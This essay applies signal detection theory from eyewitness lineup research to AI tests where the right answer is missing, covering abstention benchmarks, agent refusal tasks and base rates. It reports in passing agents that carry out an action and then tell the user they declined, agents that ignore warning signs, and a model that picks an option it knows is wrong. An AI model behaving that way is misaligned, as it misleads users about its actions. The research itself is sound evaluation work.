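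A model may instead notice that the right answer is missing and pick a wrong one anyway, as GPT-5-mini did in one response that Kim and Jung reprint. The question was how many points a network needs before it must contain either three points that are all joined to each other or two that are not joined. GPT-5-mini correctly worked out that the answer is 3 and wrote that 3 was not among the choices. It then recalled a better-known version of the problem whose answer is 6, decided that the question must mean that version, and picked 6.

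The scoring rule could even make such a guess worthwhile. If p is the chance that the marker will accept an option, picking it earns 4p − (1 − p) points on average, which is more than zero whenever p is above 20%. However, the models' guesses probably didn't depend on these odds. When Kim and Jung tried penalties of 0.5 and 2 points, which move the break-even chance to 11% and 33%, the rates of false commitment hardly changed. The wording of the instructions made much more difference.

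A tester could ask whether the right answer is on the list before asking for a choice, to measure how often models detect that it is missing and pick an option anyway. A model that answers no and then picks an option is either choosing because the format calls for a choice or guessing what the tester meant. A model that answers yes has either failed to detect that the right answer is missing or accepted a wrong option as right.

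The remaining idea is that models choose the closest option. Another of GPT-5-mini's responses seems to show this. The model calculated the sum of a series as 1.58198, found that 1.581 was no longer listed, and picked 1.618 as "the closest choice among the options".

As with the witnesses in Wells's removal experiment, though, a pick like this doesn't prove that the model compared the options. The model could have picked 1.618 because it seemed better than the other options, or because its standard was loose enough to accept a rounded answer.

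Showing the options separately can distinguish these possibilities, and Wang and colleagues did something close to this. They turned each option into a true-or-false question, so that the model had nothing to compare it with. GPT-4o still accepted about 30% of the wrong MMLU options as true, and LLaMA 3 70B accepted 56%. At GPT-4o's rate, at least 30% of lists with three wrong options must contain one that it would accept, and about two-thirds would if its mistakes were independent. When Wang and colleagues replaced the right answer with meaningless characters and allowed "no answer" as a response, GPT-4o failed to give that response on about 40% of the questions. A loose standard could therefore produce all of those failures without any comparison between options. A tester could check this by seeing whether the wrong options that a model picks from lists are the same ones it accepts when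 shown them alone.

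## Measuring the ability to reject separately from caution

A model that declined every question would make no false commitments on answer-absent items, but it would be useless. A low rate of false commitment may mean that a model detects when the right answer is missing, or only that it declines often. To find out which, a tester has to let the model decline on answer-present items too and count how often it does. Kim and Jung did not give models the option to decline on those items.

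Psychologists who study memory have used signal detection theory to deal with this problem since the 1950s. For these questions, the theory assumes that each item gives the chooser some amount of evidence that the right answer is missing. The amount varies, but it is higher on average when the answer really is missing. The amounts for items with and without a right answer form two overlapping bell curves. The chooser declines whenever the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. Moving the criterion changes how often the chooser declines both kinds of item, but it doesn't move the curves.

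Let H be the share of answer-absent items that the chooser declines, and F the share of answer-present items.

- Discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1, 16% into about −1 and 98% into about 2. If the threshold is k standard deviations above the middle of the answer-present curve, then z(F) is −k. The middle of the answer-absent curve is d′ higher than that of the answer-present curve, so z(H) is d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) removes k and leaves d′, the distance between the middles of the two curves. The second formula gives the threshold's distance from the point halfway between them.

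| Chooser | Declines when answer absent (H) | Declines when answer present (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines readily | 98% | 50% | 2 | −1 |
| Neutral | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Declines rarely | 50% | 2% | 2 | +1 |

All three choosers tell the two kinds of item apart equally well, but the first would look far better than the third if we tested them only on answer-absent items.

A positive c here means that the chooser leans towards picking an option. The sign depends on what the tester counts as a response, so it can flip between studies. Lineup researchers usually count picking the suspect, so a positive c means that the witness is reluctant to pick the suspect. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same formulas to refusals of unsafe requests, where a lower c means that the model refuses more.

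The formulas can't be used when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. The usual fix, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. With this correction, a model that declined all 100 answer-absent items and all 100 answer-present items would have the same rate for both and a d′ of zero.

### From ratios to ROC curves

For decades, lineup researchers compared procedures by dividing the rate of correct identifications by the rate of false ones. Gronlund and colleagues explain the flaw in this ratio with an imaginary exam on which students may leave questions blank. One group loses one point for each wrong answer, and the other loses ten. The first group has a hit rate of 82% and a false alarm rate of 14%, while the second has rates of 48% and 2%. The ratio is about 6 for the first group and 24 for the second, but d′ is 2.00 for both, because the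 groups know the same amount and the heavier penalty only made the second group more reluctant to answer.

A lineup procedure that makes witnesses more reluctant to pick anyone will raise the ratio in the same way. Mickes, Flowe and Wixted (2012), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis of Eyewitness Memory*, pointed out that several recommended reforms tended to lower both correct and false identifications. The ratio could not show whether such a reform had made witnesses more accurate or just less willing to pick. They proposed using the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which medical researchers use to compare diagnostic tests.

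A researcher can draw the curve from witnesses' confidence. The first point counts only high-confidence identifications, the next adds medium-confidence ones, and the last includes them all. Gronlund and colleagues give an example calculated from a model of memory.

| Identifications counted | Guilty suspect identified | Innocent suspect identified | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence only | 37% | 2% | 18.5 |
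| High or medium confidence | 50% | 6% | 8.3 |
| All | 63% | 15% | 4.2 |

The same witnesses produce all three ratios, so no single ratio measures how good their memory is. The ROC curve plots the second column against the third. When a procedure has a higher curve, witnesses identify more guilty suspects at the same rate of false identification. The area under a complete curve is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. Lineups give only the left-hand part of the curve, because even if every witness picked someone from a fair six-person lineup, only about a sixth would pick the innocent suspect. Researchers therefore compare the areas under that part.

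### Where to count the filler picks

A witness can pick the suspect, pick a filler or reject the lineup, but an ROC curve only separates suspect picks from the other two responses. Mickes and colleagues grouped filler picks with rejections because, they argued, neither puts the suspect at risk. Wells, Smith and Smalarz (2015), in *ROC analysis of lineups obscures information*, objected that filler picks and rejections are each evidence that the suspect is innocent, and that the curve hides this.

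Critics also argued that fillers can make a procedure look better than it is. In a showup, every mistaken pick is of the innocent suspect, whereas in a lineup most mistaken picks are of fillers. The critics called this filler siphoning and thought it could explain why lineups have higher ROC curves than showups. Wixted and Mickes (2015), in *ROC Analysis Measures Objective Discriminability for any Eyewitness Identification Procedure*, replied that witnesses do distinguish innocent from guilty suspects better in lineups. Rotello and Chen (2016) note in *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* that fillers also draw some picks away from guilty suspects, so siphoning lowers the identification rates for both innocent and guilty suspects.

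How filler picks are counted can reverse a result. Rotello and Chen discuss an experiment that compared fair lineups with biased ones, in which some fillers looked nothing like the culprit. Fair lineups had the larger area under the ROC curve when only suspect identifications counted. Biased lineups had the larger area when picking a filler from a target-absent lineup also counted as a false alarm, because implausible fillers are easy to rule out. Rotello and Chen think only the first comparison matters to the police, who need to know whether the suspect is guilty.

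Another critic, James Lampinen, simulated witnesses with equally good memories and found that showups still had a higher curve than six-person lineups. Rotello and Chen repeated the simulation with a full range of thresholds. Over the range of false identification rates that a six-person lineup allows, the areas under the two curves typically differed only in the fourth decimal place.

In *Distinguishing Between Investigator Discriminability and Eyewitness Discriminability*, Smith, Yang and Wells (2020) proposed a fuller curve that uses suspect picks, filler picks and rejections. It measures how well an investigator could judge guilt from the witness's response. Yang, Burke and Healy (2025) write in *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* that researchers still disagree about whether such curves describe the witness or the investigator.

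Tests of AI models avoid much of this dispute, because every pick on an answer-absent item counts as the same error. But a similar problem arises on answer-present items, where a model can choose the right answer, choose a distractor or decline. The d′ defined above counts the first two as the same, since neither is declining. A model could therefore have a high d′ and still get many answer-present items wrong, so testers should also report its accuracy on them.

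### Questions about the Arctic

The results in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) show a very large difference between caution and discriminability. Each of the 194 questions was about one finding from a paper on Arctic science. Every question had four possible answers and a fifth option, "I abstain from answering". In the answer-absent version, another distractor replaced the right answer. Eight models answered both versions three times, giving up to 582 responses per model for each version.

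On average, the models declined to answer only 5 percentage points more often when the answer was missing, while their rates of false abstention ranged from 0% to 63%. The last two columns below show the results of applying the formulas to the published rates for three of the models.

| Model | Declined, answer present | Declined, answer absent | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 0.31 | −0.49 |
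| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 0.28 | +0.22 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.84 | +2.46 |

By d′, Sol is easily the best of the three at noticing a missing answer, even though it picked a wrong option on 98% of the answer-absent items. That ranking depends on about 13 responses. Sol declined roughly 12 times when the answer was absent and once when it was present, and the 12 could have come from as few as four questions, each asked three times. The log-linear correction lowers its d′ to 0.77. If Sol had declined five answer-present items instead of one, its corrected d′ would be 0.32, level with Astra's. Wilcox and colleagues found that only Astra's and Fable's increases were statistically significant after adjusting for having tested eight models.

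The formulas also assume that both bell curves are equally wide. The example from Gronlund and colleagues comes from a model in which guilty suspects vary more than innocent ones in how well they match memory. The d′ formula gives 1.72, 1.55 and 1.37 for the example's three rows, although the witnesses' memory is the same in all three. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) examined how three small language models' internal probabilities separated their right answers from their wrong ones, and found unequal widths in all 42 conditions tested.

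Nobody has measured the widths for the Arctic questions, but a modest difference between them could explain Sol's lead. Suppose the answer-absent curve is 1.25 times as wide as the other, a typical ratio in experiments on human recognition memory. A single ROC curve then fits all three models within the margin of error. On that curve, with their false abstention rates held fixed, Astra, Fable and Sol would decline 71%, 50% and 2.2% of the answer-absent items. The models may be equally good at noticing a missing answer and differ only in how readily they decline.

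Models may also have chosen "I abstain from answering" because they didn't know the answer, which is a good reason to abstain even when the right answer is listed. Astra seems to have done this often. Based on the published figures, when the right answer was listed and Astra chose an option, it was right about 92% of the time, compared with about 70% for Fable and 58% for Sol. The test counts Astra's abstentions (63%) as errors, but many users would prefer them to guesses.

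Ignorance can't fully explain Astra's failures to decline, though. Astra gave the right answer in about 34% of its responses to answer-present items. If it had recognised all those answers and declined whenever they were missing, its rate of declining would have risen from 63% to 97%. It rose only to 74%, a shortfall like the one in Wells's removal experiment. Some of Astra's right answers may have come from luck or elimination, which a correct-conditioned analysis would partly control for.

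Some items may be faulty. Language models wrote the questions and distractors and then checked them against the source papers, but no Arctic scientist reviewed any of them. Wilcox and colleagues don't know how common faults are.

Models can do much better when they don't have to rely on memory. Eltahir and colleagues' results for Gemini 3.8 Flash on merged lists imply a d′ of about 1.8 for questions about a passage the model could read. Its d′ on the Arctic questions was 0.26, even though Wilcox and colleagues set it to reason at length and Eltahir and colleagues did not.

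### Agents that should sometimes do nothing

An AI agent, which carries out tasks with software tools, faces a similar decision when something makes a task wrong or impossible. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of automatically generated tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that contradict each other.

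Liu and colleagues' main measure, paired accuracy, gives credit only when the agent handles both tasks in a pair correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random averages at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. They also calculated d′ and c, counting abstention as the response, so a positive c means the agent leans towards acting.

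| Model | Paired accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 2.06 | +0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 1.73 | +0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4% | 1.63 | +0.29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 1.78 | +0.47 |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 1.39 | +0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.7% | 1.49 | +0.85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 1.32 | +0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 0.99 | +0.54 |

Paired accuracy rules out the two trivial strategies, but it still mixes discriminability with caution. If its errors are independent, an agent with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion (c = 0) gets 84% of each kind of task right, and so about 71% of pairs. If c shifts to +1 or −1, the same agent gets 98% of one kind right but 50% of the other, and so 49% of pairs. In the table, GPT-5 has a slightly lower d′ than Gemini 3 Flash but scores 10 points higher, because Gemini 3 Flash is much too ready to act.

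The top two models reached almost the same score in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90.5% of the tasks it should have carried out and correctly abstained on 65.4% of the others, while Claude Opus 4.7 completed 76.5% and correctly abstained on 79.0%. Newer models don't always discriminate better. Between DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, d′ rose only from 1.27 to 1.32, while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76.

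Unlike a witness, an agent can also act and decline in the same run. In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which agents should have abstained, the agent carried out the critical action or delivered the report and then told the user that it had declined. In another 17.8%, the agent took no critical action but never said that anything was wrong. Liu and colleagues count both as failures.

In 74% of the failures on tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, the agent carried on after a warning sign appeared in a tool's output. This does not fully support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that agents mostly fail to comply rather than fail to notice, because an agent can receive information without understanding it. In one of their cases, location records put a pedestrian in two places about 7 km apart within ten minutes, and none of the models they examined worked out that this was impossible.

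### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

Ordinary accuracy hides the difference between ability and caution even more than paired accuracy does. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, compared two small models on When2Call, a test of when to use a tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost identical accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, with equal weight given to cases that needed the tool and cases that didn't. But Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. Gemma would therefore improve by calling the tool more often, and Phi by calling it less.

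Dong and colleagues also noted that c describes a threshold relative to one test's mix of easy and hard cases, so a c of 0.5 on one test needn't mean the same as 0.5 on another. To get a fixed scale, they built FlipAct, a test in which a formula gives the strength of the case for acting. Each question describes a physical state and a tool, and asks whether using the tool would be wise. If v is how far the state is from normal and e is the tool's effect, the evidence for acting is |v| − |v + e|, which is how much closer to normal the tool brings the state.

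A very dry room has v = −2 and a humidifier has e = +2, so the evidence is 2 − 0 = 2 and the answer is yes. A dangerously wet room has v = +3, so the evidence is 3 − 5 = −2 and the answer is no. Dong and colleagues then fitted a curve to how often each model answered yes at each level of evidence. The curve's steepness measures discriminability, and the point where the curve crosses 50% is the criterion.

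They tested 44 open models. Within most families, larger models discriminated better, but size didn't determine the criterion. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, which are the same size, had criteria on opposite sides of zero. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could estimate well with extended reasoning switched off, 18 were too reluctant to act.

Some of that reluctance was only a preference for the word "No". Dong and colleagues tested for this by reversing the question so that "No" meant acting, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. The preference accounted for most of the reluctance in 4 of the 16 models they tested, while the other 12 were still reluctant after accounting for it. A model's apparent readiness to decline a multiple-choice question could likewise depend partly on how the tester words the option for declining.

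A model's criterion on FlipAct was also almost uncorrelated with its criterion on When2Call (correlation −0.01). Discriminability carried over better, with significant correlations on three of four other tests. A model that declines too readily on one set of questions may therefore answer too readily on another, so testers should measure its caution on the kind of question they care about.

The strongest evidence that the ability to reject is separate from caution in AI models comes from changing one without the other. Dong and colleagues altered the internal activity of four models to make them readier to act, then trained an unaltered copy of each to imitate the altered version. The copies became readier to act on all six other tests, while the area under the ROC curve changed by no more than 0.02 on the five tests where it could be measured. Accuracy generally rose where a model had been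 too reluctant to act, and mostly fell or barely changed where it had been too eager. Training the models on correct answers instead made them better at discriminating on new FlipAct questions, raising accuracy by 17 to 24 points, but that improvement did not carry over to the other tests.

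## How often the right answer is missing

How far a user can trust a model's pick depends on d′, c and the base rate, which is the share of questions that list the right answer. Suppose a model picks the right option on 85% of answer-present items, picks a wrong one on 10% and declines to answer the other 5%. It also picks an option on half of the answer-absent items. The table shows its results on 1,000 questions at two base rates.

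| Outcome | 80% list the right answer | 50% list the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the right option | 680 | 425 |
| Picks a wrong option although the right one is listed | 80 | 50 |
| Picks an option when none is right | 100 | 250 |
| All picks | 860 | 725 |
| Share of picks that are right | 79% | 59% |

The model responds to each kind of question the same way in both columns, but its picks deserve less trust in the second because more of them come from questions with no right option. Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let b be the base rate, R the share of answer-present items on which the model picks a right option, W the share of those items on which it picks a wrong one, and A the share of answer-absent items on which it picks any option.

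Share of picks that are right = bR ÷ [b(R + W) + (1 − b)A]

At a base rate of 20%, only 29% of this model's picks would be right. As the base rate falls, its decisions to decline become more reliable, while its picks become less reliable. When it declines, the right answer is missing 71% of the time at a base rate of 80%, and 91% of the time at a base rate of 50%.

Police also need to know how likely a suspect is to be guilty once a witness has picked them. In the example from Gronlund and colleagues, witnesses identified 63% of guilty suspects and 15% of innocent ones, a ratio of 4.2. Multiplying the odds of guilt before the lineup by this ratio gives the odds afterwards, so it is the right number to use here, although it is a poor measure of memory. If half of all suspects are guilty, the odds rise from 1 to 4.2, which is an 81% probability of guilt. If 35% are guilty, the odds rise from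 0.54 to 2.3, which is a 69% probability.

### How many real lineups contain the culprit

In most experiments, half the lineups contain the culprit, but the real share is unknown and probably varies from place to place, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Psychological science can now tell us how many innocent suspects*. Wixted and Mickes know of only one estimate for a real jurisdiction (*Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, 2025). It comes from robbery cases in Houston, Texas. *Estimating the reliability of eyewitness identifications from police lineups* (Wixted, Mickes and colleagues, 2016) analysed 348 photo lineups from those cases in 2013. Witnesses picked the suspect in 114 lineups, a filler in 104 and no one in 130.

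Filler picks are always mistakes, so they can be used to estimate how often witnesses guessed. In a fair six-person lineup, a witness who guesses is five times as likely to pick a filler as the suspect. The 104 filler picks therefore imply that about 21 of the suspect picks were guesses, and that the witness recognised the culprit in the other 93 or so. On this simple model, at least 93 of the 348 lineups, or 27%, must have contained the culprit.

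These counts alone can't narrow the share any further, because the 93 recognitions could come from 93 lineups whose witnesses all recognised the culprit or from 186 lineups whose witnesses did so half the time. Wixted and colleagues therefore used a signal detection model that also includes the witnesses' confidence. Witnesses were highly confident in 71 of the 114 suspect picks but in only 17 of the 104 filler picks. If guilty suspects usually match memory that strongly, witnesses will seldom miss them, so most lineups in which nobody picked the suspect probably had no culprit. The best-fitting base rate of guilty suspects was 35%, so about two-thirds of the suspects were innocent.

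A base rate of 50% fitted the data significantly worse. The size of that difference implies a margin of error of very roughly 11 percentage points either way, if the model's assumptions hold. Wixted and Mickes checked the method on a laboratory experiment with 6,230 participants by hiding which lineups contained the culprit. The method gave 45% where the true share was 50%, and 60% where it was 61%. When they mixed the data to make the true share 35%, it gave 32% and 37% for the two ways of showing the photographs. These results are good, but they come from far more lineups than the Houston study had.

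The main worry is that witnesses may have picked some innocent suspects for reasons other than memory of the crime, such as having seen a suspect's photograph on social media. The model would then count some innocent suspects as guilty, and the true base rate of guilty suspects would be lower than 35%. Wixted and colleagues gave descriptions of the culprits to people who had not seen the crimes and asked them to find the suspects in 30 of the lineups. They succeeded 18% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. This rules out the explanation that suspects obviously fitted the description better than the fillers, but witnesses could still have seen a suspect's picture before the lineup.

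Wixted and Mickes later fitted a model that allows for such bias and again got 35%, with no sign that innocent suspects attracted extra picks. They had first confirmed that the model could recover the correct figure from biased data, but those tests used at least 100,000 simulated lineups. With only 348 real lineups, the model could easily miss a moderate bias.

### Requiring evidence before a lineup

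Police can influence the base rate, or how often lineups contain the culprit, by choosing whom to put in a lineup. Wells, Yang and Smalarz (2015), in *Eyewitness identification*, argue that the justice system should treat the base rate as something it controls, like the instructions or the choice of fillers. They used many published experiments to work out how far the base rate would have to move to match the effect of each of these procedures. Fairly modest changes in the base rate could affect the reliability of identifications more than the procedures psychologists had mostly studied.

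In the earlier example, raising the base rate from 35% to 50% increases the probability that a picked suspect is guilty from 69% to 81%. To get the same increase by changing the procedure, police would have to cut false identifications from 15% to 8% without losing any correct ones.

Wells, Yang and Smalarz relate their analysis to whether police should need reasonable suspicion before putting someone in a lineup. The arithmetic favours such a rule if it keeps out many more innocent suspects than guilty ones. Suppose police would otherwise hold 100 lineups, 35 of them with the culprit, and the rule stops 40, including five with the culprit. The culprit is then in 30 of the remaining 60, so the base rate rises from 35% to 50%. At the rates in the example, false identifications fall from about ten to between four and five, while correct ones fall from 22 to 19. The 2020 guidelines include a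 rule of this kind, advising police to write down their grounds for suspicion before holding a lineup.

The Houston data raise doubts about how well it would work. Officers recorded independent evidence of guilt against 97 of the 114 suspects whom witnesses picked, and against 67 of the 130 in lineups that witnesses rejected. That makes 164 suspects, not counting those in lineups where the witness picked a filler. But an estimated base rate of 35% means only about 122 of all 348 suspects were guilty. Either the estimate is too low, or officers believed they had evidence against dozens of innocent people. Some of the evidence may also have emerged only after the lineup. A rule that accepts any evidence at all might therefore keep out few innocent suspects.

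### Whether witnesses adjust to the base rate

A sensible witness should demand a stronger match when the culprit is less likely to be in the lineup. Therre, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *On the possible advantages of combining small lineups with instructions*, tested the effect of telling witnesses that the culprit was unlikely to be there. About 2,000 people in two online experiments watched a staged attack and then saw four lineups each. Some received this instruction, and others were told only that the culprit might not be there. Regardless of the instruction, half of each person's lineups contained a culprit.

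Witnesses who were told that the culprit was unlikely to be in the lineup picked someone less often. When they saw six photographs together, they rejected 70% of the lineups without the culprit, compared with 53% after the neutral instruction. But they also rejected more of the lineups that contained the culprit, 52% compared with 38%. Therre and colleagues used a model that separates recognising the culprit from guessing, and estimated that the instruction cut guessing from 45% to 29%.

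The instruction probably also reduced recognition slightly. Estimated recognition fell by 4 to 7 percentage points in all four comparisons, and a combined test would show that chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers concluded that the instruction did not affect recognition because none of the four changes was significant on its own.

It also told witnesses to pick someone only if they were very certain, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of the stated base rate. Because "unlikely" is not a number, we also can't tell whether witnesses adjusted by the right amount. A real witness who isn't told the base rate would have little chance to adjust for it, because most see only one lineup and don't learn whether they were right.

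### Base rates in AI tests

On ordinary multiple-choice tests, the share of questions that list the right answer is meant to be 100%, but mistakes bring it slightly below that. Kim and Jung dropped 47 questions, 3.8% of their original set, because the official answer appeared to be wrong. Some of those may still have listed the right answer under another letter, so the share with no right option could be smaller. A model that never declines to answer loses almost nothing on a test like this. The mistakes matter more when testers measure how often a model declines questions it should answer. If 4% of the questions thought to include the right answer don't, a perfect model will decline that 4% and be wrongly marked down for it.

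Tests of abstention have far lower base rates. AbstentionBench combines 20 sets of questions, some of which nobody could answer as asked because, for example, they omit a necessary fact or rest on a false premise. Most are not lists with the right option removed. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a sample of 8,220 questions, 44.7% of them unanswerable. The sample included up to 500 questions from each set and kept that set's proportion of unanswerable ones, so the figure doesn't show how often users ask unanswerable questions.

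An F1 score for abstention can't be interpreted without knowing what proportion of the questions were unanswerable. Arora and colleagues trained a small model to say "I don't know" by giving it partial reward for doing so, then measured abstention with the F1 score, which combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. The most cautious version of their model averaged 0.68, and a comparable model without this training averaged 0.59. A model that declined all 8,220 questions would score 0.62, because 44.7% of them were unanswerable and it would miss none of those. If only 10% were unanswerable, the same strategy would score 0.18. The comparison with the published averages is rough, because averaging scores over separate sets of questions can give a different figure from pooling the sets.

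### Telling a model the proportion

A tester could tell the model how many questions lack a right answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, examined how models use such information in a different task, judging whether a person or an AI wrote German texts. Laubrock told the models in the prompt that either about 20% or about 80% of the texts were AI-written. Laubrock tested six open models, each before and after the training that turns a model into an assistant.

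Raising the prior probability that a text is AI-written from 20% to 80% changes the prior odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. By Bayes' rule, the odds that any given text is AI-written should also grow 16-fold. Laubrock measured the shift on a logarithmic scale, where the correct value is ln 16, or 2.77. Before assistant training, all six models shifted too little, with values from 0.18 to 1.40. Afterwards, five shifted too much, with values from 3.67 to 10.93, multiplying the odds by about 40 to more than 50,000. The sixth, OLMo 3 Think, still shifted too little.

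The trained models also gave more extreme odds in response to the texts themselves, so part of the overreaction reflects a general change. The shift also depended on wording. In the trained version of Gemma 3 4B, it fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the sentence named the human share first, although the information was identical. The stated proportion mainly changed how readily the models answered "AI" and had no consistent effect on how well they told the texts apart, which they did badly throughout.

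This task gives a reason not to assume that a model would adjust by the correct amount if told that 20% of questions have no right option. The evidence is indirect, because one of the task's two answers is always right. A tester who states the proportion should measure its effect at several values and in more than one wording.

### Choosing a proportion and correcting for it

A sensible default for measuring a model's behaviour is to make half the items answer-present and half answer-absent, which gives enough data to estimate the rates for each kind. With 1,000 separate questions, 500 of them answer-absent, the margin of error on a 50% rate of false commitment is about 4 percentage points, compared with about 10 if only 100 items are answer-absent. Using each question in both forms, in separate conversations, also keeps differences in subject matter from being mistaken for differences in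 behaviour.

The even split should not carry over into the final score, because few real uses are likely to have a base rate of 50%. A tester can instead put the measured rates and the base rate of the intended setting into the formula above. The table does this for the three models from the Arctic test by Wilcox and colleagues, using approximate rates calculated from the published results. A response is correct if the model picks the right option, or declines when there is none.

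| Model | Correct responses, 50% missing | Correct responses, 10% missing | Picks that are right, 50% missing | Picks that are right, 10% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 54% | 38% | 54% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 45% | 38% | 64% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 30% | 52% | 29% | 52% |

Astra gives the most correct responses and Sol the fewest when half the questions lack a right answer, but the order reverses when only a tenth do. Most of Astra's frequent abstentions then count as mistakes, because the question did have a right answer. When Astra does pick an option, it is still the most likely to be correct at both rates. The better model for a given use therefore depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, as well as on how often the right answer is missing.

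This correction works only if the model would behave the same way in the new setting. It fails if the prompt there states a different proportion and the model reacts to it, or if the questions without a right answer are harder to recognise than those in the test. The tester also needs to know how often the right answer is missing in the new setting. Unlike police, the operator of an AI system can often estimate this by having experts check a random sample of the lists the model receives. If 20 of 100 lists lack a right answer, the true share is probably between about 13% and 29%, and the tester can calculate the results for both ends of that range.

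## Instructions and ways to decline

The standard warning to witnesses, that the culprit may not be in the lineup, owes much to an experiment that Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine published in 1981. Florida Tech's *Eyewitness Errors* describes how a man working for the researchers walked into a lecture, argued heatedly with the instructor and staged an act of vandalism. On one of the next three evenings, 100 witnesses viewed live lineups, some with the vandal and some without. Malpass and Devine told some witnesses, in effect, to choose someone, and gave the rest an explicit option to choose nobody.

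When the vandal was absent, 78% of the first group picked someone, compared with 33% of the second. When he was present, the second group identified him at least as often as the first, so the better instructions seemed to have no drawback. But the experiment was small, and if the groups were equal, only 25 witnesses saw each kind of lineup with each instruction. In groups of that size, chance is very unlikely to produce a 45-percentage-point difference, but it could easily hide a 10-point drop in correct identifications.

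Nancy Steblay combined the available experiments in a 1997 meta-analysis and also concluded that neutral instructions reduced false identifications without changing correct ones. Steven Clark, one of the researchers behind the WITNESS simulations, reanalysed the same data in 2005 and found that the instructions reduced both. Mickes, Seale-Carlisle and colleagues (2017), in *ROCs in Eyewitness Identification*, explain that signal detection theory predicts Clark's result. If an instruction only raises the criterion, so that witnesses demand a stronger match, some who would have picked the culprit will now pick nobody.

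### Four instructions compared

Mickes and colleagues tested this prediction on about 5,000 people, who watched a video of a man stealing a laptop from an office, played Tetris for five minutes and then saw six photographs. Everyone could choose "not present". The four main groups received different instructions.

- Encouraging: too many witnesses choose "not present" when the culprit is there, so pick the likeliest person unless certain that he is absent.
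- Plain: pick the man from the video if you see him, and otherwise choose "not present".
- Warning: the plain instruction, plus a statement that he may or may not be in the lineup.
- Discouraging: innocent people have gone to prison because of wrong picks, so choose "not present" unless 100% certain.

The percentages below come from the published counts. The lineups without the culprit had no designated innocent suspect, so the last column shows all the picks from those lineups divided by six.

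| Instruction | Culprit identified | Lineup with culprit rejected | Anyone picked, culprit absent | Estimated false identifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | 78% | 9% | 61% | 10.1% |
| Plain | 75% | 16% | 37% | 6.1% |
| Warning | 74% | 19% | 35% | 5.8% |
| Discouraging | 57% | 39% | 24% | 4.1% |

Correct and false identifications both decrease from the top of the table to the bottom, as they should if the criterion is moving. When suspect picks are counted as the response, c rises from 0.26 to 0.78, while d′ stays between 1.9 and 2.2. The table also shows how early researchers could have missed the drop in correct identifications. Between the encouraging instruction and the warning, picks from target-absent lineups fell by 26 points, but correct identifications fell by only 3, a change that an experiment the size of Malpass and Devine's had almost no chance of detecting.

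The warning itself made almost no difference. Witnesses who heard it picked someone from 35% of the target-absent lineups, and witnesses who received the plain instruction did so from 37%, a gap well within the margin of error of about 6 points. Both groups had a "not present" option. Malpass and Devine's two groups differed in whether they had that option and in whether the instructions pushed them to choose. Either difference could explain the large early effect better than the warning that the culprit might be absent.

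The discouraging instruction seems to have done some harm beyond moving the criterion. A fifth group received the warning and also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. If police had ignored picks made with less than 50% confidence, this group's estimated false identification rate would have been 4.2%, about the same as under the discouraging instruction. But 68% of witnesses would have identified the culprit, compared with 57% under the discouraging instruction. Mickes and colleagues knew of no suitable significance test for this gap and called it a trend, though the standard errors did not overlap.

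They suggest that witnesses obeyed the demand for 100% certainty to different degrees. Uneven obedience lowers accuracy even if everyone's memory is equally good, as the fifth group's results can illustrate. Counting only picks made with 100% confidence, witnesses correctly identified the culprit in 11% of lineups and made false identifications in 0.2%. Counting every pick, the rates were 74% and 5.9%. If half of all witnesses obeyed the strict rule and half ignored it, the rates would average 42% and 3.1%. If everyone instead used a threshold of 60% confidence, the rate of false identifications would be almost the same, 3.2%, but the rate of correct ones would be 60%. This is because the ROC curve, which plots correct identifications against false ones, bends so that the average of two points on it lies below the curve.

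Mickes and colleagues therefore suggest that police who want more caution should keep a neutral instruction and apply a confidence threshold afterwards. Police could use a low threshold for continuing to investigate someone and a high one for bringing charges. Many departments instead add to the warning, telling witnesses that the investigation will continue either way, that they need not identify anyone, and that clearing an innocent person matters as much as convicting a guilty one. When Mickes and colleagues wrote, nobody knew whether these extra statements affected discriminability.

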